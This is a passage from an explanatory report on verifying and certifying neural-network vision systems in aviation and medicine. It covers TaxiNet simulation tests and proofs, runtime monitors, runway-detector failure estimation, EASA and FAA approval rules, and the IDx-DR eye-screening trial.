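| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The network in the last row did better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained networks along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the testers trained the network from the second row further on more pictures of the intersection, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. As ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns, training data that reduces one risk can increase another. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a failure rate of 14% is far too high for a safety-critical system, and describe TaxiNet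 as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

The method depends most on the simulator's fidelity. X-Plane can reveal failures only in conditions it renders, and it appeared to render no rain at settings below about 25%. A failure in the simulator matters only if a real camera could produce a similar image. The percentages also depend on the mix of scenes, which included starts at up to 30 degrees from the runway's direction, so they do not estimate how often the system would fail in service.

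Tests on a real runway can check the simulator. Boeing (2025) reports automated taxiing demonstrations with a Cessna at a NASA facility in California, in which the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. The experimental systems used machine learning, according to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*.

### A generative model in place of the camera

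Random runs can miss a failure, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. (Sydney Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) Their version of the network reads greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. The proof required a mathematical description of the pictures the camera could produce from each position, so they trained a second network to provide one.

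This second network came from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces pictures and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real examples, which here were 10,000 pictures from X-Plane. As the two train against each other, the generator's pictures become more realistic. This generator receives the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error, plus two numbers that vary the picture for a given aircraft position, for instance by showing or hiding a dash of the centreline.

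The generator's output is a picture, which is also TaxiNet's input. Joining the two networks gives one network with four inputs, each with a known range, and existing proof methods can handle that. The analysis then has four steps:

1. Divide all combinations of cross-track error and heading error into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could command, given any position in the cell and any picture the generator can produce there.
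3. Use these limits to work out every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat step 3 to see whether the aircraft could ever reach a cell beyond the runway's edge, 10 metres from the centreline.

The proof succeeded for nearly all starting positions on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. It was inconclusive for aircraft near an edge and pointing outwards, which probably have no time to turn. At the taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline moves sideways by almost 0.9 metres each second. The analysis also showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would, after 16 seconds, either have left the runway or be in a small region near the centre.

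These are white-box proofs, since the verifier needs all the weights of both networks. They allow for any picture the generator can produce at every moment, so they also cover errors that persist from one frame to the next. But they don't apply to pictures the generator can't produce. The training pictures all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway with no intersection, so the generator is unlikely to produce a picture of one. The proofs would therefore not reveal the failures that Fremont and colleagues found at intersections.

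Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers the camera's pictures by calculating the distance from each training picture to the nearest picture the generator could produce. This revealed that one version of the generator, which was rejected, had learned to draw the runway only between the dashes of the centreline. This method cannot reveal conditions missing from the training pictures. TaxiNet may also give different estimates for two pictures separated by a small distance in pixels, because neural networks sometimes react strongly to small changes.

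Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) addressed part of this weakness in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* by replacing the GAN's two extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. The extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which real conditions a range of them covers. With physical quantities, a proof can cover a stated range of conditions. The new generator's average pixel error on unseen runway pictures was also about a fifth lower than that of a GAN of the same size.

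The new method was applied to a different problem from the taxiing proof, a simulated car that must brake for an obstacle. An earlier GAN-based analysis of this problem had left 38% of the starting conditions undecided. The new method decided all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, even though the greyscale images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

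Using colour pictures and their own generator, Akinwande and colleagues reached a verdict on more than 80% of the cells, but only after replacing the perception network with one that is easier to verify. The replacement's average error in estimating distance was more than twice the original's. They trained and tested their generators only on simulated pictures, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generators to a real camera.

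### A table of measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed both the camera and the network from the analysis. They ran a 24-layer version of TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures from Boeing and counted how often it confused one position with another. Since their model of the controller works in discrete steps, they sorted the network's estimates into five classes of cross-track error and three of heading:

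| Actual heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 pictures) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 pictures) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 pictures) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the analysis, this table replaces the camera and the network. Whenever the modelled aircraft points straight ahead, the controller receives the estimate "straight" with a probability of 67.5%, "left" with 30.4% and "right" with 2.1%. The table and simple rules for steering and movement together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

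PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The table's size depends only on the number of classes, so the method works for a network of any size. The analysts need only the network's outputs.

### A small version with three positions

To illustrate the calculation, suppose an aircraft has three possible positions: left of the centreline, on it or right of it. If the network estimates "left", the controller moves the aircraft one position to the right. If it estimates "right", the controller moves the aircraft one position to the left, and if it estimates "centre", the aircraft goes straight on. The aircraft leaves the runway if it moves left from the left position or right from the right position.

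| True position | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Centre | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Right | 1% | 19% | 80% |

The two sides are mirror images, so the calculation can combine them. Let c be the probability that the aircraft is in the centre, s the probability that it is on either side, and f the probability that it has left the runway. One step changes them as follows:

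- new c = 0.90c + 0.80s
- new s = 0.10c + 0.19s
- new f = f + 0.01s

| Step | Centre (c) | Either side (s) | Off the runway (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 89% | 10.9% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 11.0% | 0.21% |

The aircraft leaves the runway only after at least two errors, one that moves it off the centreline and one that misjudges which side of the centreline it is on. After the third step, the risk of leaving the runway grows by about 0.11 percentage points per step and reaches about 10% after 100 steps.

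The result is very sensitive to the table's entry for the rarest error. If testers had only 100 pictures taken from the left, there would be a 37% chance that the network misread none of them as "right". In that case, they would enter 0% in the table, and according to the model, the aircraft could never leave on that side.

TaxiNet's heading table contains a zero because the network misread none of the 2,101 left-heading pictures as "right". By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but the calculations were too slow to go beyond four steps. In most of them, they had to leave out confusions that never occurred in the data. They could include these confusions in one three-step calculation, and the interval barely changed.

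### When errors last longer than one step

The most important assumption in this method is that errors at different steps are independent. In the three-position example, the model draws a new error at every step, as if each picture were unrelated to the one before. The stop-sign example showed why independence is unlikely on a road, and it is also unlikely on a runway because a shadow lasts for many frames.

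Suppose instead that the lighting fixes the network's errors for a whole run. In 5% of runs, the network reads "right" whenever the aircraft is in the centre. In a fifth of those, or 1% of all runs, it also reads "right" when the aircraft is on the left. The same happens equally often with left and right exchanged. The error table is unchanged, but the aircraft now leaves the runway at the second step in 2% of runs, 20 times the earlier figure. In all other runs it never leaves, so the total after 100 steps is still 2%, compared with about 10% for independent errors. Assuming independent errors can therefore underestimate the risk over a short distance and overestimate it over a long one.

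Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, relaxed a related assumption, that all pictures come from one fixed distribution. They divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones and made a separate error table for each. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the chance of straying too far from the centreline over 40 steps, for an aircraft that very probably starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead:

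| Lighting | Highest chance of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The single table in the last row treats the lighting as if it changed at random from one step to the next, so its result of 30.7% describes neither a bright day nor a dark one. With separate tables, a safety engineer could consider limiting the system to bright conditions.

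The order of conditions is often unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derived a limit on the chance of failure that holds for any order. Suppose the chance of failure in each block of 20 steps is at most ε when the aircraft's starting position meets a stated requirement, and that the aircraft still meets this requirement when the next block begins. The chance of failure over k blocks is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, the limit for ten blocks is 9.6%. Within each block, however, the model still draws every error independently, so it would miss the effect of a shadow that causes errors throughout a bright afternoon, unless someone made a separate table for shadows.

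### An untrusted network with a monitor

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, let TaxiNet steer the aircraft but added runtime monitors that can slow or stop it. They added the monitors because, according to Cofer, DO-178C allows no unintended functions and engineers cannot rule them out in a network. The team did not try to show that TaxiNet is accurate.

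Three of the monitors estimate the cross-track error by conventional means. One adds up velocity measurements from GPS, another finds the centreline in the camera picture by detecting edges and patterns, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector uses whichever estimate currently has the highest confidence. If the aircraft is too far from the centreline, or soon will be, a contingency manager commands it to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the pictures resemble the network's training data, and helps determine when normal taxiing can resume.

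The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. This moves the white-box evidence from the network to small conventional components, for which engineers know how to produce it. To test this design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. For example, they trained it only on morning pictures and then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism can work, but there were too few to establish how often it would fail.

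The safety argument now depends on the coverage of the monitors, the share of dangerous situations that they detect in time. Each monitor has weaknesses. For example, a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the inertial measurements would produce a position error of 18 metres within a minute. The monitors are not fully independent of the network or of each other. An intersection that hides the centreline from TaxiNet may hide it from the edge detector too. Since the system can use the edge detector's estimate to reset the GPS position and to start the inertial calculation, one bad picture could affect all three monitors.

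Stopping can also be unsafe, because another aircraft may need the runway. Cofer's requirements include minimizing unnecessary stops, so a monitor that stops the aircraft whenever there is any doubt would not meet them.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a white-box monitor, which checks TaxiNet's neurons for patterns that had accompanied large errors on other pictures. It rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 pictures. By their counts, these included 1,143 of the 3,333 pictures whose heading the network had misclassified, about a third. The network had classified the heading correctly in the other 840, but it may have misjudged the cross-track error in some of them.

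After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. But if a shadow caused the first rejection, it would probably cause the next nine as well, and the aircraft would stop far more often than the model predicts.

Cofer leaves open whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network itself. One possible answer is to derive the monitor from an analysis of the whole loop, as Pasareanu (2024) proposes in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The analyst works out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produces them, and the monitor then checks the network's outputs against those sequences. *Assumption Generation for the Verification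 of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar analysis to TaxiNet.

In the three-position example, an aircraft that starts in the centre leaves the runway only when the numbers of "left" and "right" estimates differ by two. A monitor could count both and stop the aircraft before that happens. Such a counter is far easier to verify than a neural network, but it works only if the aircraft starts in the centre and moves exactly as the controller commands.

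## Runway and traffic detection under aviation approval rules

A company that wants to sell a vision network for aircraft needs approval from a regulator, usually the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Engineers at Xwing, a Californian developer of autonomous cargo aircraft, and a Stanford researcher proposed treating the network as a black box and estimating how often it will fail. EASA also wants evidence about the data, the training and, as far as practicable, the network's inner workings. Both approaches start with a hazard analysis.

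### From a hazard to a target

Aircraft designers ask what would happen if each function failed, and use the answer to give the function a design assurance level (DAL). The level determines how rigorous the development must be and how rarely the function may fail. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give an illustrative analysis for an autonomous aircraft that includes these entries:

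| Function | Failure | Severity | DAL | Highest probability per approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide heading | Loss of heading | Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ |
| Provide location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Detect the runway | Runway not detected | Major | C | 10⁻⁴ |

Level D, for minor failures, comes below these. The runway detector's figure is lenient, since aviation usually limits major failures to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

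The detector gets the modest level C because it is a small part of the system that locates the aircraft. It finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners, a tracker follows them from frame to frame, and a health monitor rejects implausible results, such as a sudden jump in position. The aircraft also has GPS and may receive a radio landing beam. This white-box reasoning about the system makes a black-box argument about the network feasible. If a missed runway could lead to a wrong location, the other parts would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 misses to meet the limit of 10⁻⁷.

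### Reasons for leaving the network closed

Durand and colleagues give several reasons for not examining the network itself. Researchers produce too many architectures, and change them too quickly, to certify each one. A rule that allowed only interpretable models would exclude the most capable ones and the safety improvements they could bring. Understanding the inner layers may help developers find faults, but in their view the certification argument does not need it, because it should rest on how well the whole system performs. They also considered formal verifiers too slow for the networks that aircraft makers want to use. Verifiers have since handled much larger networks, but mostly to check how they respond to small changes to a single image.

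They compare their approach to hardware qualification, but the comparison holds only partly. Many hardware failures come from wear or chance, so testing a batch of parts gives a failure rate for the next batch. A trained network and all its copies give the same wrong answer every time they receive the same image. The network's failure rate therefore depends on how often the aircraft meets the images it gets wrong, and testers need to know that frequency as well as the network's answers.

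For certification, Durand and colleagues would require a company to trace whatever is needed to rebuild the final model, as well as the certification dataset, a set of images that developers never see. They also encourage tracing the training data but doubt that this is critical, since the same data could produce many different models.

Their own safeguards nevertheless depend on training records. Under a policy they call "healthy" overfitting, they train the detector on the runways at all 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline serves, plus alternates, so that the training data includes every runway it will encounter in service. A company can show this only with a record of the training data. It also needs that record to prove that it did not train on any certification image.

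### Nine flights of held-back data

A certification team keeps some of the images from every data-collection campaign and releases the rest to the developers. All images from one landing go into the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

| Set | Real flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, synthetic | none | 5,000 |
| Validation, for choosing between models | 10 | 4,067 |
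| Certification | 9 | 3,488 |

Nine flights are far too few to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach. That would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. If each of the nine flights had one approach and the detector passed them all, the true failure rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The certification flights may also use the same runways as the training flights, in which case they would mainly test new landings on familiar runways. The published scores are an average precision of 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for its corners. Both come from the validation set, which the developers used to choose the model.

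Held-back data also become less useful as developers submit a model, receive the results and try again. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and developers submit 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Durand and colleagues reduce the risk by telling developers only the general character of the failures and keeping secret the images the model failed on. Limiting the number of submissions would also help.

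### Estimating the failure probability from 999 images

The case depends on simulation because the real images cannot support the target. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) develops the estimator and applies it to a prototype of the runway detector.

Each test condition x consists of an angle of descent, from 1 to 7 degrees, and a distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The X-Plane simulator draws the view from that position as input to the runway detection network. The outcome is 1 if the network misses the runway and 0 if not. A weighting p(x) represents how much each condition matters in operation, and is larger for angles near 3 degrees and short distances.

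Testers could draw conditions at random according to p and count the misses, but measuring a rate of 10⁻⁴ to within about 10% would take around a million images. Moss and colleagues instead fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome for conditions nobody has tried. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby conditions tend to have similar outcomes. For every condition it gives a predicted probability of failure, f̂(x), and an uncertainty, which is small near tested conditions and grows with distance from them. The method then works as follows:

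1. Choose a condition where the surrogate is very uncertain, with a preference for likely conditions. This searches for unknown failures.
2. Choose a condition on the edge of a predicted failure region, where f̂(x) is close to 0.5. This establishes where the region ends.
3. Draw a condition at random from inside the predicted failure regions, in proportion to p. This checks the failures that contribute most to the total.
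4. Run the network on all three, add the outcomes to the data and fit the surrogate again.
5. After the last round, lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over all the conditions and calculate

P(fail) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ),

where g(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate's predicted probability of failure at that point is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the grid has only four points, with weights 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and the surrogate predicts failure at the last two. The estimate is 0.009 + 0.001, or 1%. Even if most of the tests were run at those two points, this would not inflate the estimate, because the weights come from p, not from the number of tests.

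Moss and colleagues ran 333 rounds, producing 999 images. The network missed the runway in 571 of them, whereas random sampling would have produced about six misses. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, and it stabilized after a little over 400 images. A single run therefore covered all three tasks of black-box validation, which are finding failures, identifying the most likely one and estimating the overall probability of failure.

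On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were all within 1% of the true value after 999 tests. On the problem that most resembled the runway detector, random sampling gave no usable estimate even with about 250,000 tests. Each kind of search mattered. In an experiment with two separate failure regions and only 90 tests, the error was 3.6% with all three kinds of search and 94% with searching along the edges alone, which can stay with one region and never find the other.

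The detector's 0.58% is 58 times the limit of 10⁻⁴. Durand and colleagues use this result to illustrate what an applicant could do next. The applicant could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where Durand and colleagues expect it to meet the limit. It could improve the model in the conditions where it fails. It could also repeat some of the tests in a real aircraft to check whether the results match the simulator's.

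### What the estimate depends on

The weighting p has a large effect. The two papers report the same failure probability but use different weightings, and Durand and colleagues describe a run of only 33 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the 333 that Moss and colleagues report. The weightings differ most at long range, where the proposed limit of 2 nautical miles suggests that many of the failures lie:

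| Weighting of distance | Share of the weight beyond 2 nautical miles |
|---|---|
| Moss and colleagues | about 5% |
| Durand and colleagues | about 18% |
| Equal weight at all distances up to 4 nautical miles | 50% |

An aircraft flying at a steady speed spends equal time at every distance, as in the last row. Moss and colleagues gave more weight to short range because the aircraft is more likely to need a detection there. That is a reasonable judgement about importance, but the result then reflects that judgement as well as how often the network fails. They acknowledge that the result depends largely on p, and suggest learning p from flight records.

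The units also differ, because the limit applies to a whole approach and the estimate to a single image. As with the stop signs, the danger depends heavily on how the misses cluster. Misses only at long range would affect the first part of every approach, but misses only at unusual angles could last through a few entire approaches, which is much more dangerous. To get a rate per approach, testers would have to simulate whole approaches with the tracker and the health monitor running.

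Moss and colleagues count only missed runways as failures. Misplacing a runway corner can be worse, because the aircraft then receives a wrong position instead of none. In the hazard analysis above, a wrong latitude is rated hazardous, while a missed runway is rated only major. The health monitor should catch some of these position errors, but the 0.58% does not include them.

Finally, the method needs so few tests because it assumes that neighbouring conditions behave alike, and small pockets of failure can break that assumption. Under the weighting that Moss and colleagues use, a pocket around an angle of 3 degrees and a distance of 1 nautical mile, covering only about a 90,000th of the tested area, would carry a weight of 10⁻⁴. That pocket alone would use up the whole allowance, and a search with 999 points could easily miss it. The method also provides no confidence interval for systems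 that always give the same output for the same input. The demonstration varied two conditions, and adding weather, time of day and different runways would make both the search and the final grid much harder.

The estimate is still useful because it located weaknesses efficiently and showed clearly that the prototype was not good enough. Showing that a better network is good enough, at 10⁻⁴, would need much more support from outside the simulator. Both papers report that the work was supplementing the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

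### EASA's learning assurance

EASA has tried to obtain some of that support from the way developers build the network. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency's view that assurance should shift to the data and the learning, and that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on operational data the network has never seen. EASA's name for this is learning assurance. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report its definition, it means systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. (Cofer also led the team that added monitors to TaxiNet.)

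EASA worked out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, in the two CoDANN studies. In the first, from 2020, they examined how far existing guidance applied to neural networks. Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, which goes down from requirements to parts and back up through tests of the parts and the whole. In the 2020 study, they extended this to a W. Developers go down and up once to train and verify a model, then again to put it on the aircraft's computer and verify that version. *CoDANN II* (2021) names the stages, and EASA's later concept papers attach objectives to them.

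The developers first state what the component must do and define its operational design domain, which for a runway detector would include the runways, weather, light and angles of approach. They then require the data to be complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and check that the data meet these requirements. They must document the data from collection onwards so that an auditor can trace each version of the model back to the images used to develop it. Daedalean's studies also proposed a distribution discriminator, a tool for judging whether a dataset covers the intended conditions.

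Before training, the developers choose the type of model and the performance measures, and identify the training hardware and software. If they want to use the training process itself as evidence that the model is safe, they must qualify these tools. EASA prefers them to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the finished model, which no longer changes. Durand and colleagues take a similar position.

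The developers test the trained model on independent data and must quantify how much worse it could perform on new data than in development. They must also examine the two kinds of robustness that the CoDANN studies distinguish. Algorithm robustness concerns how much the detector would change if the training images were slightly different. Model robustness concerns how the finished detector responds to small changes in its input, such as whether it still finds the runway when the image is a little noisier. A company can test model robustness with the final model alone, but to test algorithm robustness it has to retrain the network several times and compare the results.

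Aircraft computers usually cannot run the model in its original form, so engineers convert it, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. The conversion can change the model's outputs. Durand and colleagues discard any detection with a confidence below 0.7, so a runway that scored 0.701 before conversion and 0.699 afterwards would be discarded. EASA requires developers to document every such change and show that it does not make the model worse. If they later change the computer, they must analyse which earlier evidence still applies.

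During integration, engineers test the converted model on the target computer against the component's requirements, then verify the larger system in the conventional way. In a separate stage, people independently check the data and the learning. If the developers split the data incorrectly, for example by putting frames from the same landing in both the training and test sets, the error would inflate all the later scores.

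EASA distinguishes the explanations that developers and auditors need from those that pilots need during a flight. For a vision network, developers might use heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. A heatmap centred on a parked truck would show that the detector was using the wrong evidence. One centred on the runway would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the corners are in the right place. Durand and colleagues doubt that such techniques can offer the insight that certification of ordinary software provides. EASA partly allows for this by expecting extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk where nobody can fully explain a model's logic.

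As in the stop-sign example, very little of this evidence requires anyone to interpret a weight.

### Why a failure rate is not enough for EASA

According to Durand and colleagues, EASA regards an estimate of the failure probability as necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because a careful process can still produce a poor network, and because the hazard analysis requires a number. EASA's general reasoning for why the estimate is not sufficient is clearest in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, where EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

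Suppose every night-time image in the training and certification sets shows a runway with its lights on, and the detector has learned to look for the lights. The simulator also always draws them. The detector passes every test and its estimated failure probability is low, but it may fail on a night when some of the lights are out. The network's outputs in these tests would not reveal the problem, but a reviewer who examined the data could notice that it included no unlit runways at night.

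Durand and colleagues could rightly answer that the fault here lies in the operational design domain, which should have listed broken lights. But their method depends on that list being complete, and a second group reviewing the data might find what the first group left out. Records of the data also help engineers find out after an incident why the network failed and which other conditions might make it fail for the same reason.

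EASA's position also has precedent, since learning assurance requires for data the kind of process evidence that DO-178C already requires for code. A black-box argument is most likely to succeed at level C, where the required failure rates are less extreme than at level A. But with nine certification flights and a simulator, Durand and colleagues were still far short of the evidence they would need, so EASA's demand for more seems justified.

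### Objectives that are hard to check

EASA's own objectives are also difficult to meet. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that developers would typically support the required limit on generalisation error with a mixture of tests and theory. Textbook theory shows how far apart the two can be. If a test set contains n independent images that played no part in development, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

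For 3,488 images, the added margin is about 2 percentage points. This gives a meaningful limit, but one far from 10⁻⁴. The true margin would be wider because consecutive video frames are not independent.

A theoretical limit based on the training images has to allow for the fact that the optimiser chose the network to fit those images. In its simplest form, it adds the logarithm of the number of networks that training could have produced, N:

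true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n).

A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each can take 2³²⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ forms, so ln N is about 220 million. With 23,442 training images, the margin is about 69. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this limit is correct but useless. Theorists have derived much tighter limits, but the number of images still restricts how tight they can be. Even if the network made no errors on 23,442 independent test images, the result would support a limit of only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. In practice, then, this objective has to be addressed through testing.

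Representativeness is harder still. A company can count how many of its images show rain, or a descent steeper than 4 degrees, and compare the counts with flight records, but it can't do this for conditions that nobody thought to record. Durand and colleagues suggest two statistical indicators from FAA research, one for how well a model fits its data and one for whether the training set covers the operating range. They say the FAA had developed these only for a single neuron with no activation function, which amounts to fitting a straight line. It is an open question whether the indicators are meaningful for a runway detector, which has millions of weights.

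EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), on three of these problems: the completeness and representativeness of data, generalisation, and robustness. For data, the project's report proposes what EASA describes as a selection grid of methods, along with tools the researchers tried in practice. Developers use the grid to choose methods suited to their application. This guidance is useful, but it does not set a pass mark that an auditor could apply to any dataset, and regulators must still judge case by case whether an applicant chose sensible methods and did enough with them.

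EASA has responded to the uncertainty by limiting what it will accept. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first consider only components that learn offline from labelled examples, and none at level A or B. It also will not lower a learned component's level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system. That could be a problem for Xwing's argument, which places the runway detector at level C within a location function at level B.

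### PilotEye and the wait for approval

Daedalean's PilotEye tests whether a company can meet such requirements with a real product. It uses cameras to find aircraft, helicopters and drones, and warns the pilot. It supplements existing traffic systems, many of which depend on radio signals from the other aircraft. Because PilotEye uses cameras, it could detect a glider that transmits nothing. If it misses an aircraft, a pilot who has kept looking out of the window is no worse off than without it.

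Daedalean developed PilotEye with Avidyne, an American avionics company. Hughes (2023) reported in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* that Avidyne hoped for FAA certification in 2023, with EASA validating it at the same time. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits for certification at level C, and that approval was likely by the end of the year. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri at that month's Paris Airshow that the company had developed a certification method with both agencies. In October 2025, AOPA, the American pilots' association, still described PilotEye as undergoing certification. It is unclear whether either agency has approved it since.

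The delay shows that agreement on a method in principle can come years before an approved product, even for a system that only advises the pilot. It is unclear from the delay alone whether the evidence caused the difficulty and, if so, which evidence did.

### Rules in preparation

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, describes what applicants should expect but states that its objectives are not yet definitive guidance. In the meantime, EASA can apply them to individual projects through special conditions. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that also responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the specifications would apply to all branches of aviation and require more assurance for systems with more authority or a greater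 effect on safety. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses and that a second proposal would adapt the framework to individual branches.

A new version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers what EASA calls Level 3 AI, where the human user may be remote or absent. (These AI levels describe how the work is divided between people and machines, and are separate from the design assurance levels.)

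The FAA, by contrast, wants to learn from individual applications before it sets general rules, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. It would use existing methods wherever they are adequate, start with functions of low criticality, and at first approve only "learned" systems, which no longer change, and not "learning" systems, which keep adapting in service. It also warns against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design it.

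The FAA's early test case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is at level D and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. The case is easier than runway detection in one important respect, because testers can in principle compare the network's recommendations with the original algorithm's, much as a Safety Net's developers compare its answers with a table.

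Both agencies also look to a joint standard, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, from two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers both the model and the software that prepares its data. Its approach is partly black-box, since it treats safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, but it also sets objectives for the data and the learning process. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

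The first issue of the standard will apply only to models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to level C. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard analysis, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis results in a higher level. The standard would therefore not cover a camera network that guided a landing by itself, with nothing to catch its errors.

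## An eye-disease screening system approved on a clinical trial

A screening test for eye disease, unlike Xwing's runway detector, can be useful even if it misses one patient in ten. A trial with a few hundred patients can measure an error rate of that size. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images. The system, now sold as LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans.

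A staff member at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their quality, and the staff member retakes any set it rejects. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, then search for the signs that eye doctors use: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned component combines the detectors' outputs to determine whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist.

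### The trial and its reference standard

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on people with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. They enrolled 900 participants at ten primary care sites in the United States. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The trial therefore covered the encompassing system of camera, staff and software, not only the network.

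The trial checked IDx-DR's answers against better information than the system had. A certified photographer used a different camera to take stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of each participant's retina, and also took a scan that shows swelling. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing IDx-DR's answers.

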